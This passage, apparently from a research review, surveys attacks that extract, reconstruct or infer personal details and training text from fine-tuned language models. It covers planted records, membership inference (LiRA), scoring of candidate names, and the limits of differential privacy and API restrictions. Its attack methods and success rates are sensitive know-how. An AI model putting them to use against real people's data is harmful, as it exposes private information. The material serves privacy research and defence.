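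When each secret appeared in 10 training records, the attack used 20 queries to recover about 37 of 100 passwords, 22 of 100 e-mail names and 17 of 100 logins. When each secret appeared in only one record, the attack recovered none. When secrets appeared five times, the attack succeeded only if the attacker had planted records.

The restricted interface reduced leakage. Smart Reply puts a marker at the end of each incoming message, and the model writes its reply after the marker. An attacker with direct access to the model can also write the start of the reply, such as "email id is". In a simple comparison, this recovered about 15 e-mail names, while attacking through the product's interface recovered about one.

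Jayaraman and colleagues tested two defences:

- **Early stopping.** They ended training after two passes over the data instead of 10, when performance on unseen text was best. The attack then recovered only three e-mail names and about one login, but still 22 passwords.
- **DP.** At an epsilon of 1, the attack recovered almost nothing, while perplexity on unseen text rose from 48 to 59. At an epsilon of 100, with 100 planted records and each password repeated 1,000 times, it recovered up to 27 passwords.

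These numbers do not measure how often real secrets would leak, because the researchers chose secrets that their scrubber would miss and took the passwords from a list of the 10,000 most common. The attack often recovered secrets with low exposure, the measure of memorization used in canary tests. Exposure depends on a particular context, so a low value does not rule out extraction in another way.

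### Newer models and private data

More recent experiments confirm that fine-tuned models can leak personal details, but they make the simple rules about repetition and model size look less reliable.

The older experiments used public datasets. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, argue that such text may already be in a model's original training data, in which case fine-tuning may only make it easier to extract. Lukas and colleagues partly address this objection by excluding details that the original model produced, but this does not exclude details that the model had memorized without producing them.

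To rule this out, Furukawa and Oprea took medical and legal questions from Reddit and added invented personal details in follow-up requests, such as help with an e-mail to a doctor. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Their attacker starts with a person's name and looks for other details, whereas in the main reconstruction tests on GPT-2 the attacker started with a sentence and looked for the name.

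Common answers are a problem for this attack, because a model may suggest Chicago for almost anyone. For cities and dates of birth, the researchers therefore compared two prompts, one that mentions the target (*P*ₜ) and one that does not (*P*g), and ranked the leading candidates by

$$\mathrm{score}(C)=\log \Pr(C\mid P_t)-\log \Pr(C\mid P_g)$$

A city scores higher the more its likelihood rises when the prompt includes the person's name, so a city that is likely with or without the name scores low.

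On the medical data, an attacker who knew only a person's name and had 50 guesses found the right city for 15.7% of targets, the right e-mail address for 15.9%, and the right date of birth for 0.2%. With five guesses, the rates were 2.5%, 4.6% and 0.1%. Some of these successes are probably luck, since 50 guesses cover many large American cities and e-mail addresses often contain their owners' names. Knowing more about the person, such as their symptoms, could raise the success rate substantially.

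In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used private records from a German hospital to fine-tune models to write follow-up plans from patients' discharge summaries. Names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans, so training never rewarded a model for predicting them. The attacker supplied the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. The table shows how many times each model completed the name correctly.

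| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 91 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 47 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 70 |

The original models had no access to these private records, so their correct answers were presumably guesses from the context. Without the comparison to the original models, the 70 correct answers from the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B would look like evidence of a serious leak. Fine-tuning increased the number of correct answers only in the four smallest models. The totals also include repeats, so the 91 correct answers from Llama 3.2 1B covered only 15 different names. A looser test that accepted any name in the dataset gave mixed results. Some models showed large increases, including Llama 3.1 8B in one version of the test.

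### Repetition and the position of a secret

Szep and colleagues found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often individual names leaked. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorized them only when the researchers increased the learning rate (the size of each training update) about tenfold.

This does not necessarily contradict the proportional effect in GPT-2. Lukas and colleagues grouped details by number of occurrences and averaged within each group, which hides differences between individual names. Repetition can raise the average risk even if it predicts poorly which name will leak. The training also differed, because the GPT-2 models learned to predict every word of a document, including the names.

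*Unmasking the Secret Code*, by researchers at OpenAI, isolates this difference with planted four-digit codes. They fine-tuned models to rewrite draft e-mails, and the correct answer always included the code. If the code was also in the draft, the model learned to copy it and often could not recall it later, even after many repetitions. If the code was missing from the draft, the model had to memorize it to produce the right answer, and later recall could become reliable.

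How well a model memorized a planted code also depended on the other codes in the data. A code that occurred twice showed clear signs of memorization when the data also contained codes that occurred up to 64 times, but none when every code occurred twice. Models could also memorize codes that appeared late in training better than codes that appeared earlier and more often. An auditor therefore cannot establish a safe number of repetitions from a single canary test.

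### Defences and measurement in newer studies

Szep and colleagues also compared defences. On the discharge summaries, DP with an epsilon between 2 and 8 reduced leakage by over 60% on the looser test, more than any other method, but training was unstable and results varied a lot between runs. Methods applied after fine-tuning gave more consistent results. One trained the model to prefer text with the personal details masked, rather than the original text. This may not stop a determined attacker, since researchers have undone similar training in commercial chat models.

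Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The rank sets how many weights are added. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, found that a higher rank increased memorization of medical text in LLaMA-2, though each further increase had less effect. When Szep and colleagues raised the rank eightfold, the total number of leaks stayed the same, but the leaks exposed details about more people.

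Some newer studies also depend less on automatic taggers. Szep and colleagues used pathology reports with personal details marked by people and checked by medical professionals. *TRAP* (2026) uses student essays with names, addresses and phone numbers already marked. It splits the essays into two halves, fine-tunes one model on each, and uses each model as a comparison for the other. If only the model trained on an essay can complete a phone number in it, that model is unlikely to have guessed the number by luck.

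## Whether membership inference and differential privacy predict extraction

Research at the IEEE symposium gives reasons to doubt that a good membership inference result or a strong differential privacy (DP) guarantee means a model won't reveal its training data. Many auditors rely on one of these measures, and they rarely search a model for every secret in its training data.

### From PII inference to membership inference

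Lukas and colleagues compared PII inference with membership inference by defining each as a privacy game, a formal contest in which a challenger trains a model and an attacker guesses something the challenger has hidden. In the membership game, the challenger flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a training sentence or a fresh sentence from the same source, and the attacker guesses which it is. In the simplest PII game, the challenger shows a training sentence with a name masked, along with either the right name or a random one, and the attacker guesses whether the name is right.

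A PII inference attack can serve as a membership inference attack on any sentence that contains a personal detail. To test whether "Maria Keller was admitted to the hospital in May" was in the training data, an attacker can mask the name and run the PII attack on the rest. If the attack ranks Keller above other names, the sentence was probably in the training data.

The converse, using a membership attack to recover a name, is harder. Such an attack normally compares unrelated sentences, but here it would have to distinguish a sentence about Maria Keller from the same sentence with Aisha Noor's name, a difference of only a few tokens.

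The researchers also looked for a link in practice. They gave each sentence a memorization score based on the difference between its perplexity under the target model and under shadow models. They reported that on GPT-2-Large, sentences with higher scores were more vulnerable to reconstruction, but they give no correlation coefficient in the text, so the strength of the link is hard to judge. Passages that the model generated from an empty prompt scored close to zero, although the extraction attack collected its names from such passages.

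Their tests of defences show that the two risks can differ widely. They measured membership inference by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random training sentence above a random outside sentence, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.96 for the undefended model, 0.82 for the scrubbed model and 0.5 for the DP model. The scrubbed model leaked no names that the tagger could find, despite its high AUC. Although membership inference did no better than guessing on the DP model, an attacker with 100 candidate names still picked the right one 8% of the time.

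### Protecting contributors and protecting subjects

A DP model can leak names partly because DP protects the people who contributed records, who are not always the people the records describe. Suppose three colleagues each send an e-mail mentioning that Jane Doe has cancer, and their company trains a model on all its mail. DP limits what the model reveals about whether any one e-mail was in the data. But even without that e-mail, the model could learn the diagnosis from the other two, so it can still disclose Doe's illness.

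Treating all of one author's e-mails as a single record does not solve this, because the diagnosis appears in e-mails by different authors. The company could try to protect groups of authors, but it seldom knows in advance who belongs to one. Protecting large groups also requires so much noise that the model becomes much less useful.

Lukas and colleagues still consider protecting contributors a reasonable substitute in many cases, because people don't share sensitive information widely. This protection works best for a fact that appears in a single record.

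### Average success and worst cases

The way researchers score a membership test can also make it misleading. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), presented at the 2022 IEEE symposium, compares two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but only attack A reliably exposes anyone.

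A real attack, which labelled an example as a training example if the model's loss on it was low, had the same problem. It was right about 60% of the time on an image classifier, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which its rule treated as the most likely training examples. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all from outside the training data, as the attack had labelled them.

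The authors therefore recommend measuring the true-positive rate, the share of training examples that an attack finds, at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 sentences, of which 1,000 were in the training data. With a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack wrongly flags 9,900 sentences, so even if it finds all 1,000 training sentences, most of the sentences it flags were not in the training data.

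Their own attack, LiRA, takes into account that some examples are easier to predict than others:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models on similar data, half of them with the target example and half without it.
2. The attacker records each model's confidence on the example, on a suitable scale, and fits one bell curve to each half.
3. The attacker checks which curve better fits the target model's confidence.

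If the two curves have means *μ*ᵢₙ and *μ*ₒᵤₜ and variances *σ*²ᵢₙ and *σ*²ₒᵤₜ, the score for a confidence *c* is

$$\Lambda=\frac{p(c\mid \mathcal N(\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}}))}{p(c\mid \mathcal N(\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}}))}$$

On a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia sentences, LiRA identified 1.4% of the training sentences at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An earlier attack identified 1.0%, although its average accuracy was slightly higher (65.7% versus 65.6%).

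Measuring attacks at low false-positive rates is still standard in recent work such as *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026). Lukas and colleagues instead report averages, and say they did not study attacks that find few details but are nearly always right. Their averages may therefore be low even if an attacker could confidently recover the details of a few people.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that outsiders cannot estimate the false-positive rate of a membership inference attack on a commercial model, because they don't know what the training data are or how the company chose them. The paper accepts three methods as sound ways to prove that a model trained on particular data: extraction, random canaries, and watermarked text.

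### An ordering of privacy games

Researchers had defined these games in many slightly different ways. In *SoK*, a paper at the 2023 IEEE symposium, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) put five of them into a common form and worked out when protection in one guarantees protection in another.

They measure success by advantage, which compares the attacker's success rate *p* with the rate *g* that the attacker could reach without the model:

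$$\mathrm{Adv}=\frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

For example, an attacker who picks the right name 8% of the time when chance is 1% has an advantage of about 7%.

In DP distinguishability, the strictest game, the attacker chooses two datasets that differ in one record and guesses which dataset the challenger used. The table shows whether protection in this game or the membership game carries over to the others.

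| Game | What the attacker tries to learn | Covered by protection against DP distinguishability? | Covered by protection against membership inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Yes | – |
| Attribute inference | A missing part of a partly known record | Yes | Yes |
| Reconstruction | A whole record, when the attacker knows all the others | Yes | No |
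| Property inference | A statistic of the training population, such as the share of women | No | No |

PII reconstruction resembles attribute inference because the attacker knows part of a record and tries to infer a missing detail. Protection against membership inference doesn't extend to the reconstruction game in the table, where the attacker knows far more. The membership game also averages over random records, which can hide a few vulnerable ones.

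The ordering gives developers a reason to prefer DP to passing a membership test, because protection in the strictest game implies protection in three others. But the strength of that protection depends on epsilon. Ignoring delta, DP limits the attacker's advantage in the strictest game to (*e*^ε − 1)/(*e*^ε + 1). At an epsilon of 1 this limit is 46%, but at an epsilon of 8 it is 99.9%, which rules out almost nothing.

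A guarantee in one game can also imply only a weaker guarantee in another. If a defence limits the attacker's advantage in guessing one of 100 possible attributes to 0.5%, the corresponding limit for membership inference is 100 times higher, or 50%.

### Why extraction does not fit the ordering

Liu, Evans and Xiong argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that extraction from a commercial model does not belong in this ordering. The other games measure how much the model improves on what the attacker could have guessed without it. An extraction attack succeeds if the model outputs the protected text, however easy that text was to guess. Low distinguishability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing extraction.

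Resistance to membership inference is not sufficient to prevent extraction. A model might complete a famous passage correctly half the time even without one particular record containing it. If adding that record raises the probability to 51%, an attacker can barely tell whether the record was in the training data, but anyone can still obtain the passage in about two attempts.

A training record can be easy to detect through membership inference but still hard to extract. For example, adding a record to the training data might raise the probability of a random string in it from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. This millionfold increase makes membership easy to detect for someone who already has the string and can see the model's probabilities, but an attacker trying to get the model to output the string still needs about a million queries on average.

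Their formal proof compares upper limits on an attacker's success in the two games, but this does not by itself show that an attacker can reach those limits. The examples are more direct. A training procedure that ignored the record would have an epsilon of zero for it, yet the model could still reproduce the famous passage. This half of the argument matters more for copyright than for personal details, because a detail found in many sources is seldom secret.

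The authors also explain why only some researchers found a link between membership inference and extraction. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Enron e-mails and compared four membership scores with the probability of extraction. Scores based only on the model's likelihood tracked extraction fairly well. Scores that corrected for how predictable the text was, using zlib compression or a second model, tracked it less well. These included the score that was best at detecting membership, which tracked extraction least well of the four.

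The most extractable texts were either repetitive ones, such as form e-mails, or unusual ones with few plausible continuations. Membership risk depended mainly on how much better the fine-tuned model predicted a text than a reference model did. An audit based only on membership inference could therefore miss the texts that are easiest to extract.

### Tests on larger models

LiRA takes a lot of compute on language models because the attacker has to train many of them. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. When they trained each model for one pass over the amount of data usually recommended for its size, AUC stayed below 0.7. For a 140-million-parameter model, AUC reached 0.753 after one pass over a smaller dataset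 and 0.797 after 10 passes over the recommended amount. These attacks are therefore probably a greater threat to models fine-tuned with several passes.

They then took the 1,000 examples that LiRA most confidently identified as training data for a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were training data. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each example and calculated its chance of producing the next 50. For the easiest of the 713 to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. As in the random string example, the attack detected membership but the text was impractical to extract.

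In a test on GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, membership inference helped an attacker find training text among the model's outputs only slightly more often than plain likelihood did. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave the model 50 tokens of a training passage, generated 20 continuations and used different scores to pick the most likely original. Plain likelihood picked the right one for 49.0% of 15,000 passages, and the best membership score for 49.2%.

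Membership scores were somewhat more useful for checking whether the chosen continuation was correct. On the same passages, the best score compared a continuation's likelihood with and without the known opening. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 44.8% of correct continuations, while plain likelihood identified 39.4%. The benchmark uses passages that are fairly easy to extract, so a real attacker would probably face more false positives.

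The same authors fine-tuned two small models on Enron e-mails and prompted them with the text before a phone number. The models completed 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers that the researchers had included once, and 73.6% and 94.4% of those included five times. Because the e-mails are public, the models may have learned some of the numbers before fine-tuning. Plain likelihood separated correct numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 on both models. The score that had worked best on GPT-Neo did slightly better on one model and worse on the other.

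### How much leakage a DP guarantee allows

The ordering of games says that DP limits reconstruction, but not by how much. Liu, Evans and Xiong quote a bound that depends on *p*₀, the attacker's chance of guessing the record without the model:

$$\Pr(\text{success})\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1+1/p_0}+\delta$$

At an epsilon of 8, *e*^ε is about 2,981. If the attacker could guess correctly one time in 100, the bound is 2,981/(2,980 + 100), or about 97%. If the chance is one in a million, the bound is 2,981/(2,980 + 1,000,000), or about 0.3%. These figures, like those in the table, omit delta.

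| Chance of guessing without the model | Highest success rate at epsilon 1 | Highest success rate at epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

DP therefore protects a random phone number far better than a name on a short list. With 100 candidates, Lukas and colleagues measured a success rate of 8%, while the bound allows up to 97%. We can't determine from this measurement whether their attack was weaker than the best possible one or the training leaked much less than the worst case.

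The comparison is also loose because the bound applies to a single record, while names recur across records. Under the standard rule for groups, epsilon doubles when two records are protected together. If a name with a one-in-a-million chance appears in two records, the bound at a nominal epsilon of 8 rises from 0.3% to about 90%. Names in the court cases occurred about five times on average.

### Measuring extraction by the number of queries

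As an alternative, Liu, Evans and Xiong propose measuring extraction by its cost. A model's public interface (API) is (*l*, *b*)-inextractable if any black-box attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries on average to obtain any protected sequence of *l* tokens. If *p*\* is the highest probability of obtaining a protected sequence in one attempt, then

$$b=-\log_2 p^*$$

If the most exposed 50-token passage has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing per attempt, *b* is about 19.9 and the API is (50, 19.9)-inextractable. If one passage instead has a one-in-eight chance, *b* falls to 3, however safe the others are.

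This value assumes an attacker who wants one particular passage. An attacker who would accept any of 1,024 protected passages could be up to 1,024 times as likely to succeed, which lowers the guaranteed *b* by 10.

To estimate the worst case, the authors use the model's ranking of each correct token. A token ranked fourth has a probability of at most one quarter, because three others are at least as likely. Many APIs let users change the sampling settings, and the right settings can bring the token close to that limit. For three tokens ranked first, second and fourth, the highest possible chance of generating all three is 1 × 1/2 × 1/4, or one in eight. A real attacker would not know the ranks, so this estimate is deliberately pessimistic.

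Tests with fixed settings can instead underestimate extraction. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from the 40 most likely tokens could extract only about 1.5% of 50-token passages, even with 100,000 attempts. This method can never produce a passage containing a token ranked below fortieth.

Training passages were easier to extract than comparable passages from outside the training data, but the gap was generally small, and some of the outside passages were also easy to extract.

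The authors tested several defences. They measured the share of book passages that a worst-case attacker could extract at *b* = 32, or about 4.3 billion expected attempts. The share was 20% for the original Llama model and 0.4% for a version trained to follow instructions and further trained to avoid verbatim copying. Limiting what the API reveals lowered the share to 0.03%. They did not test whether an attacker could undo the additional training, as others have done with commercial chat models.

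Differential privacy also reduced extraction from GPT-2 fine-tuned on Enron. But lowering epsilon brought only limited further reductions, especially for 10-token sequences, which are closer in length to many personal details.

### What commercial APIs reveal

How much an attacker can do also depends on what the API returns. Liu, Evans and Xiong compared several commercial services. Some of the models now have successors, and providers can change what their APIs return.

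| API | Next-token probabilities shown | User can adjust sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI | Top 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Top 20 | Yes |
| Google Gemini | Top 20 | Yes |

None of these services provides the full list of next-token probabilities that Lukas and colleagues assumed. Their reconstruction and inference attacks rank names using the probability of every token in a sentence. A list of the top 20 tokens will often omit an unlikely name, and without any probabilities the attacker cannot directly compare names. Their reconstruction and inference rates are therefore more relevant to a developer auditing its own model than to an outsider using one of these services. Their basic extraction attack needs only generated text, so hiding probabilities does not prevent it.
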